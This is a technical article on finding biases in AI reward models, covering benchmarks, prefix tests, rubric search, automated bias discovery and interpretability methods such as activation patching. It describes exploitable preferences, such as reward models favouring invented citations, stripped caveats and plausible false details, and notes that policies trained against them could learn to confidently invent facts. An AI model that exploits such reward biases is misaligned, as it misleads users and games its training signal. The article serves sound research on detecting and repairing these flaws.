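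They scored eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the correct answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The averages hide large differences between patterns:

| Pattern | Lowest of the eight models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Missing part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 87.1% | 100% |
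| Caveats stripped | 21.4% | 77.1% |

GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored the 21.4%, which is 15 of 70 pairs. The 95% interval is roughly 13% to 32%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so this model prefers the version without caveats. You could not see the problem from its average over all patterns, which was 74.2%. Larger models did not always score higher either, since the one with 20 billion parameters had a lower average than two of the smaller ones.

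GPT-5-mini rewrote the benchmark's hacked answers but not its correct ones. Double rewriting removes this imbalance. Without it, a reward model that favours GPT-5-mini's polish will score worse than it should. Polish cannot have mattered much for the reversed burden of proof, where six of the eight models made no mistakes. The pairs may also differ in more than the intended fault. In the published example, a tenant asks about defences against eviction. The hacked answer adds unsupported citations, but it also omits the correct answer's advice to file a timely response and attend the hearings. A reward model could choose correctly because of the missing advice and still be vulnerable to such citations.

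### Adding a fixed prefix

Some attributes can be tested without a rewriter. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer, so the two versions differ only in those words. Few real answers begin this way, but the team used these sentences to test whether a mention of identity can move the score at all.

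The main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes stand in for preferences. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of an answer made the model score it higher than the same answer with no prefix 98.8% of the time. That figure overstates the role of gender, because "I am a man." also scored higher than no prefix 93% of the time. A more informative test compared the two prefixes directly, and "I am a woman." scored higher in about 90% of cases.

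Win rates like these measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. A bonus of 0.01 points would win nearly every comparison between otherwise identical answers, but would almost never change the result when the answers differed in quality. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on pairs where one answer was better. Without prefixes, the model was right 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the better answer raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and adding it to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18, so the bias was large enough to outweigh real differences in quality.

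Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven base models and several datasets. Before training, the base models preferred different prefixes. After training on the Reddit data, their preferences converged, and "I am a woman." ranked first among the gender prefixes in all four forums tested. On Anthropic's preference data, where language models wrote the answers, the reward models preferred no prefix at all. This suggests that the training data is the main source of the bias, so a result for one reward model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

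### Relating rewards to labelled features

An inspector with a large preference dataset can also test many attributes at once without editing any text. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the regression

r(answer) = α_i + Σ β_k · feature_k + error

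where feature_k is 1 if the answer has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α_i is a separate constant for each pair i. That constant absorbs whatever the prompt contributes to the score. Each β_k is the difference in reward that goes with feature k when the other 18 are equal.

Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without Anthropic's data and one with it. With the data, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2. Training on the data therefore moved the reward in the intended direction, though eloquence still raised the score on its own.

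The second reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Many of these disagreements may be due to faults in the data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed with it.

These coefficients are correlations, and a feature that nobody labelled can distort them. Revel and colleagues then had a small language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs, which lowered the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the human choice rose by 13%. The labels are also uncertain, since some changed when a different language model assigned them. The easiest use of such a regression is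 to choose which attributes to test with matched pairs. Finding attributes that nobody thought to label requires a search that starts without a hypothesis.

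## Discovering preferences nobody thought to test

To search for a bias that nobody has named, researchers either score every possible answer of a very short length, or ask a language model what the high-scoring answers have in common and then check its suggestions. Both approaches need only the reward model's scores.

### Scoring every one-word answer

There are too many possible answers to a question to score them all, but few enough one-token answers to try every one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. They paired the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000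 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They then sorted the tokens by score and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

A vocabulary contains word fragments, emoji, computer code and many languages, so the search covers answers that no test author would write. One small model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love". It also scored "sonder" slightly above "wonder". "Sonder" was coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A model from the same developer, built on Llama, scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest-scoring entries included fragments of code and the word "homosexuals", which had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary.

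The group's name scored below nearly all other tokens, even though most of them are also odd answers to this question. Christian and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, where such words may appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. To compare the models with people, they used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher, from more than 7,000 items. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Over all items, a model's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with another model's.

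The wording of the question matters too. Many tokens score badly as both the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, so the two lists are not opposites. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the team controlled for how positive a word is, this held for eight of the ten models on the "worst" question but only two on the "best" question. The team suggests that this preference is left over from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words.

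The method's main weakness is that its answers are only one token long, so preferences about structure, flattery or accuracy can hardly show up. For longer answers, the team used a search that starts from placeholder tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another, using the gradient to predict which swaps will improve the score. This search requires the model's weights and can miss the best answer. On the Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.6. For the same question, the search found a three-token answer, a bold-text marker followed by "LIFE.", which scored 9.4. Going from one token to three was therefore enough to bring in formatting.

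Opinion surveys also provide a complete list of short answers to score. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven reward models to score every option of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores to percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education.

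### Values inherited from the language model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from one question and two models, so it could have been chance. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for it in ten leading reward models with 54 questions, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts 263 words into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship).

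On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the models weren't just giving certain words a high score regardless of the question. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

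The same split appears in the language models before they become reward models. It is present in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the nouns, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns a starting model π₁ into a new model π₂ by making high-reward answers more probable. Running this backwards gives the reward that would have produced the change:

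r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

where c(x) depends only on the prompt and β is a positive constant. The formula works for nearly any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other. But the raw ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token that rises from 10% to 40% has only 1.4. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

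score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The second token now scores 0.35, and the first scores almost nothing. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the new one, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 shared tokens on the "greatest thing" question, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

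To see whether preference data removes the inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference shrank over the first four copies, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never disappeared.

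With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000, but that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its values as well.

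These runs tracked one pair of values and trained a small add-on to each network instead of all its weights. Full training might move a model further from where it started. The finding still matters for tracing a bias to its source, because influence functions, which are used to find the training comparisons behind a score, would not help if the preference was there before the first comparison. The source probably differs between biases, since the gender preference that Kumar and colleagues found came mainly from the comparisons.

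### A written rubric that predicts the scores

A reward model's preferences about full-length answers are too many to list, but a written description might capture most of them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for a set of marking instructions that makes an ordinary language model agree with the reward model. The objective is

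minimise over rubrics: average of KL( P_RM(A preferred to B), P_grader(A preferred to B, given the rubric) )

where the average runs over pairs of answers A and B to the same prompt. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning, a grader that also says 80% adds nothing to the loss. A grader that says 60% adds 0.09, and one that says 20% adds 0.83. The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model, the writer, produces many candidate rubrics, each with criteria and usually a scoring scheme.
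2. A second language model, the grader, applies each rubric to pairs of answers. The rubric's score is how closely the grader's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. The system revises the writer's instructions to include notes on what worked and what didn't.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on data from a general population resembling ChatGPT's users and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A top rubric for the general population ranked concrete deliverables such as code and lists above accuracy, with the comment "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone, and a possible penalty for caution. A model trained on such a reward could learn to confidently invent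 details.

The experts' rubric favoured the exact answer requested, without further options, and refusals under 60 words. It penalised invented specifics and claims to have done things the model can't do, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences may not account for all of the contrast. In a separate test on web design, ARGO's rubric for a reward model trained on judgements of appearance gave usability a low priority. That reward model had preferred a well laid-out page with broken buttons.

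For the general population, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs when ARGO trained on the reward model's labels, but only about 64% when it trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. That may be right, but they don't say in the post which labels they measured the 64% against. If they used the reward model's labels, the first set of rubrics had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same source. If they used the users' choices, the two figures measure agreement with different things. In either case, the figures don't show that the first set describes what users want more accurately.

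Agreement of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the preferences unexplained, compared with half for a coin flip. Some of the agreement must come from the grader itself, because a capable language model with no rubric would match the reward model's preference on many pairs. Training may even have increased the grader's share. Early rubrics for the expert population had explicit rules, such as a cap on the overall score of an answer with harmful instructions. Later rubrics agreed with the reward model more often, but they dropped most of these rules and left how to combine the criteria up to the grader, so their text explains less of the grader's verdicts.

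Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rubric describes how the reward model computes its scores. Suppose a reward model rewards only length, and the longer answers in the test data are also the ones with examples. A rubric that rewards examples would predict the scores well. It would fail on long, padded answers with no examples, which are rare in the data but are what a policy trained against that reward model would learn to write. Each line of a rubric is better read as a hypothesis that still needs a paired test. Sodhi and colleagues are unsure whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training a policy against the edited rubric would change the policy's behaviour as intended.

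ARGO can also miss preferences that apply only to some kinds of prompt, because it writes one rubric for a whole domain. It will miss anything the rubric's writer wouldn't mention or the grader can't detect.

### Explanations trained on the results of edits

RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, explains one pair of answers at a time and checks each explanation with the addition and removal tests described earlier. Only 36% of GPT-4o's explanations for the FsfairX reward model passed both tests. He and colleagues used the test results to train a better explainer.

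They first fine-tuned small language models to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. Each small model then wrote several sets of explanations for 4,000 pairs, and they tested all of these by editing. They used the explanations that passed both tests as preferred examples and an equal number of failures as rejected examples. A final round of training on these comparisons made the models more likely to write explanations like the successful ones. On FsfairX, the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% before this round to 48% after. On two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

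So most explanations still fail at least one test, even though the tests are easy to pass. Any rise in the score after the addition counts as a pass, however small, and so does any fall after the removal. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests.

In one example, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a wrong answer that worked step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 to a wrong answer that said v = 4 with no working. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Restating the equation in the short answer raised its score by 0.7.

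To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs and kept only explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, a language model condensed the results into six suspects:

- padding
- formal, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's details back
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

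The prompt that produced GPT-4o's explanations gave examples of shortcuts to look for, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence. At least three of the six suspected shortcuts match those examples. An explainer that learned from these examples may overlook unfamiliar kinds of preference.

The suspects did prove useful for repair. The team had GPT-4o insert one of these behaviours into the worse answer of a preference pair, and checked that the other answer was still better. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 528 to 811 such pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Both were tested on RewardHackBench and on a second benchmark of judges' biases, JudgeBiasBench:

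| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

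On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain for all three models. For Skywork, the targeted pairs added 0.4 points, or about four of the benchmark's 967 test pairs. The evidence for the targeted pairs is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data produced only about a third of FsfairX's gain and a fifth of RM-Mistral's. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, rose or fell by less than two points.

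### A loop that proposes and tests biases

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for general biases instead of explanations of single pairs of responses. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average, but a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version without it more than half the time. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

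The team searched one topic at a time, because a preference can be specific to a topic. On a broad mix of prompts, turning text into a list changed Skywork's reward by only 0.02 on average, but on requests for how-to guides it added 2.30. For each of 20 topics, the search runs as follows:

1. Six language models answer a set of prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Its instructions don't mention reward models, so that it won't just repeat known biases. The scores it sees are also reversed, which encourages it to look for faults.
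3. Another model adds each feature to existing answers with as few changes as possible. The system measures how the reward changes and which version Claude prefers.
4. The features with the best combination of high reward and low approval from Claude survive, and a language model writes four variations of each. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for several rounds.
5. The survivors face new prompts and three different rewriting models, with a correction for the number of features under test.

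After a manual check, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of them met the criteria for both the reward model and Claude.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words. On questions about politics, tripling the spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while Claude preferred the result only 2% of the time. The search reached this in stages. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the first suggestion was spelling errors, which lowered the reward. The next variation, doubled words, lowered it too. Extra spacing raised it, which led to triple spaces. An inspector, or ARGO's writer, would be unlikely to start with that idea.

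Another finding involved questions about plausible events that never happened. When the rewriter added an invented quotation from a video game's maker to a refusal such as "I can't verify" a rumour about the game, the reward rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points. This suggested a broader problem, so the team wrote a new attribute by hand, which was to include specific, false details that are not obviously wrong. Such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, though Claude preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time. The search had found a narrow case of a general bias, so an inspector should treat its descriptions as starting points for further tests.

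Some of the ten biases are debatable. When a user asked for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, the reward rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points if the response added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Claude preferred the version without this suggestion about four times in five, but some people might prefer the version with it. Wang and colleagues reviewed the final candidates themselves but, unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, did not collect ratings from a panel. Their method also can't find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model, because their definition of a bias requires the two to disagree.

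The rewrites are another source of error. Most attributes are tested by comparing an original answer with a single rewrite, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use to cancel side effects. Using three rewriters helps to show when the missing second rewrite matters. Long, multi-sentence bullet points in lists of video ideas raised the reward by 6.4 points when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 points with the other two rewriters. That candidate failed the final test.

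The search also depends on what the sampled answers contain. The team planted artificial preferences for openings such as "Sure", for section headings and for lists, then checked whether the second step suggested them. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the planted preference. Its success depended more on how many of the answers had the feature, and was highest when only some did. Later rounds can find features absent from the samples, as the triple spaces show. With a total of 320 candidates in each case, five rounds of variation also found more and stronger biases than one large round, though the team ran each setup only once.

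Early attempts to find such biases with sparse autoencoders were less successful. A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) asked whether that approach works better than simply looking at which responses the model scores highly.

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of these biases. For example, it would have to write triple-spaced text before the reward model could reinforce it. The effect also varied by topic: when they tested all 20, tripling the spaces raised the average reward on 13 and lowered it on 7. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.4 points for conspiracy theories to a loss of 3.7 for workplace emails. Explaining why the effect changes direction requires looking at the computation inside the reward model.

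## Locating where the reward is computed

To find where a preference, such as the one for triple spaces, arises in a reward model, inspectors adapt tools built for language models. Many of those tools multiply activations by the unembedding matrix. Reward models don't have one, so Nadaf's library multiplies by the reward head instead, which gives one number per layer.

Two of the library's tools, the layer-by-layer reading and component attribution, only divide up a score that the model has already computed. Activation patching replaces some of the model's activations and measures how the score changes. In Nadaf's tests, the layers with the largest shares of the score were often not the ones where patching changed the score most.

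### Splitting the score into shares

Let e be the last token's starting vector, and let a_ℓ and m_ℓ be what the attention and the MLP of layer ℓ add to it. After the last layer, the residual stream is

z = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Most current models rescale z before the reward head reads it. In a common version, RMSNorm, the model divides z by its root mean square σ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Folding those weights into the reward head's vector w gives a new vector u, and the score becomes

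r = b + (1/σ) · [u·e + Σ (u·a_ℓ + u·m_ℓ)]

Each attention or MLP component has a signed share of the score. Skywork has 32 layers, so there are 64 shares, plus one for the starting vector. The same formula works for a safety classifier with a single linear output. For a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe", w is the difference between those two words' rows in the unembedding matrix.

To explain a preference, an inspector computes the shares for both answers and subtracts. The constant b cancels, but σ doesn't, because each answer has its own σ. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds σ at the value it had when the model processed the text, which makes each layer's effect on the output linear. But σ depends on every component. A component that adds a large vector at right angles to u has a share of zero, yet it increases σ, which shrinks all the other shares.

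### Reading the preference layer by layer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines the logit lens as applying a language model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer. Nadaf's version for reward models, the Reward Lens, applies the reward head instead. For the two pesticide answers, whose scores differ by 1.0, the difference might be 0.1 after layer 16, 0.3 after layer 25 and 0.6 after layer 29 (invented numbers). Nadaf records the depth at which the difference first reaches half its final value. Here that is layer 29 of 32, about 0.9 of the way through the model.

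Nadaf ran this on about 695 RewardBench pairs for each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork reached the halfway point at an average depth of 0.90 to 0.93 in all four categories (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). ArmoRM's averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and its depths varied much more from pair to pair.

Even when the halfway point is late, an early layer may already have computed which answer is better. It may have stored the result in a direction that the reward head doesn't read, and a later layer may then copy it into the direction that the head does read. The lens would show almost nothing until that copy. For language models, researchers have dealt with this by training a separate translation for each layer, a method called the tuned lens.

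The ArmoRM figures also describe a score that ArmoRM doesn't output. ArmoRM weights its 19 qualities differently for each prompt, but the library reads along the plain average of their 19 directions. Nadaf attributes the greater variation to ArmoRM's design, but the averaging could also have caused it.

Component attribution also points to the end of the network. The last layer's MLP had one of the ten largest shares for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category that Nadaf tabulates, on both models. On Skywork, the top ten components were almost the same for every category, with an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means identical lists. This makes the lists less useful, because a component that ranks high on nearly every pair doesn't help explain why the model prefers a particular answer.

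### A case where the two measures disagree

Suppose an early component adds 0.5 to the reward directly and also feeds a late component, which adds 3 only if it gets that input. Attribution assigns 0.5 to the early component and 3 to the late one, but removing the early component lowers the reward from 3.5 to 0 because the late one then adds nothing.

The model could also have a backup component that adds nothing while the late component works, but adds 2.8 if the late component is missing and the early one is still there. Removing the late component would then lower the reward by only 0.2.

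| Component | Share of the reward | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Late | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

The two columns rank the early and late components in opposite orders, and both are correct. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" for what a component contributes straight to the output, and "total effect" for that contribution plus everything later components do in response.

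### Patching between the better and the worse answer

Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the score. The inspector runs the model on both answers and saves the activations, then reruns it on the better answer with one component's output replaced by the saved output from the worse answer. If the score falls, the preference depended on that component. This procedure, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising inserts the saved output from the better answer into a run on the worse one, and tests whether the component is sufficient to raise the score.

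Noising and denoising can give different estimates of a component's importance. In the example above, suppose that all three components write zero for the worse answer. Noising the late component subtracts 0.2, so it looks unimportant, but denoising it adds 3.

Nadaf patched all 64 components in the noising direction and compared the size of each effect with the size of that component's share. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean both measures rank the components in the same order.

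| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Each category's figures come from a single pair of answers, since patching every component takes about half an hour per pair. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs of the last three layers had the largest shares (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects in the first two layers: 30.3 points for the first MLP, 11.5 for the second and 6.1 for the first layer's attention.

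Nadaf's explanation, that other paths compensate for a missing late MLP but not for a missing early layer, is incomplete because no layer comes after the last MLP to compensate for it. If 5.6 is the last MLP's share of the difference between the two answers, swapping its output at the last token should change the reward by about 5.6 points, apart from the effect of normalisation.

The way the library handles texts of different lengths may explain the missing effect. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text, so when the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. The last MLP processes each token separately and the reward head uses only the last token, so patching this MLP would then have no effect, however much it contributes to the reward. Without the lengths of the answers, one can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from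 this.

The effects of patching early layers are also suspiciously large. Swapping every activation would give the better answer the worse answer's reward, a change that averages 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Patching the first MLP alone changed the reward by nearly five times that average. Because the two answers have different words at each position, this patch mixes information from unrelated words, and the large effect may only show that garbled input disrupts the model.

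These six correlations are therefore weak evidence about reward models in general. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) suggests, without experiments, that reward models process rare kinds of comparison in specialised parts of the network. If so, one pair per category could easily miss those parts. The library's bias probes have just as little data, with one to three pairs each.

### Backups and counterweights

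McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence of the gap between direct and total effects in language models. They measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on a whole dataset of factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, where few components remain to respond. Nadaf found the opposite in Skywork, whose late MLPs showed some of the largest disagreements, which is another reason to suspect the patching procedure.

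In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found it for single attention heads, and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these backups don't switch on at all. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, they varied the signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. For most of the later components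 they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight that always opposes the signal. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Ahmad and colleagues picked candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

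In the earlier example, a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −2.8 would subtract 2.8 while the late component works normally. Removing the late component would lose 3 and recover 2.8, for the same net loss of 0.2. Before any removal, attribution would show a share of −2.8 for the counterweight but zero for a backup that switches on only when needed. Ahmad and colleagues did not test reward models, but an inspector can look for large negative shares in the late layers before concluding that a component is unimportant.

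The size of the change also matters when choosing how to remove something. Setting a neuron to zor to its average changes its value by an amount that depends on the data and may be small or far outside the normal range. Swapping in the neuron's value from the other answer always changes it by the difference between the two values.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used removal and patching to study whether helpfulness and harmlessness compete inside a reward model. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's preference data, using six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three random seeds, and three choices of data: only the helpfulness comparisons, only the harmlessness comparisons, or both.

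The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures exaggerate the loss because when an item has two possible answers and the specialists disagree, one of them must be right, and the mixed model has to match that one.

Tanwar and Atanasova then selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each aim's data. Zeroing the harmlessness neurons in the harmless models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 percentage points. Zeroing the helpfulness neurons in the helpful models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons promote the aim they were selected for and often suppress the other.

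The detailed results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing the neurons only made the models' scores less informative, with no suppression involved. RewardBench has 17 tests with two answers each, on which guessing would score 50%. Removing the neurons moved accuracy closer to 50% in 33 of the 34 results across both kinds of specialist. For example, the harmless models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on a test where refusing was correct, and rose from 6% to 33% on alarming but innocent questions that should be answered.

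About half of the selected neurons were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons specific to one aim lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons matter, but they are among the most active for both aims, so setting them to zero may simply change the model more than removing the others does.

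In the patching experiment, which is more informative, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpful model into the mixed model, and separately from a harmless one. The models read the same text, so the positions line up. A test scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) similarly patches whole layers between a policy before and after preference training.

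| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a control | 0.375 | 0.088 |

If patching only damaged the model, both patches would tend to move accuracy in the same direction, as they did for random neurons on the harmlessness tests. Patching the shared neurons moved it in opposite directions, so they probably carry different information in the two specialists. On the helpfulness tests, the results differed little from the control. The score also doesn't measure how large the changes were. The experiment doesn't establish that competition for these neurons made the mixed models do worse. Establishing that would require training a model with separate neurons for the two aims and checking whether accuracy recovers.

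The selected neurons were mostly in the last third of the layers, which fits the late shares in Skywork. But both studies relied on the size of an activation or a share, which leaves open whether the earlier layers did most of the computation. The results also depend on the model and on how the neurons are removed. Removing the harmlessness neurons from GPT-2 Large hardly changed it, and replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave results too unstable to use.

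### Which readings support a causal claim

The Reward Lens and component attribution can show what a layer writes directly into the score. They don't show what would happen if that layer were removed, except at the last MLP, where direct and total effects are the same apart from normalisation. Nadaf recommends using them only for exploration and checking any important claim with patching. Editing the reward head to correct a bias calls for the same caution, since the head controls only the last step.

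Removing a component and measuring the change in score supports only a broad causal claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that an attention head that carries a user's stated opinion may have other functions too. Patching can identify heads that carry the opinion, but removing a head takes away everything it does. A fall in the score after removal therefore shows that the reward model uses the component, but not that the component causes a particular bias.

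Controls are essential when locating where a reward is computed. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that ranks a language model's attention heads by their link to unfair answers and then removes the top ones. A ranking based only on response length, with no fairness labels, correlated with the original ranking at −0.95 on one model and −0.77 on another. Random sets of heads gave results too varied for a single set to be an adequate comparison. One removal seemed to make the model fairer, but 31% of its output had become impossible to classify. For a reward model, the equivalent precautions are to compare against many random sets of components and to check that the model still ranks ordinary pairs correctly.

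Patching supports a more specific claim if the two texts differ only in the attribute under study and line up token by token. The prefixes "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", which Kumar and colleagues used to test for gender bias, nearly meet these conditions. If swapping one component's output between the two versions removes most of the difference in reward, the gender preference on that answer depends on that component. Patching in both directions helps avoid missing a component whose role another component can fill, and repeating the test on many answers shows whether the result generalizes.

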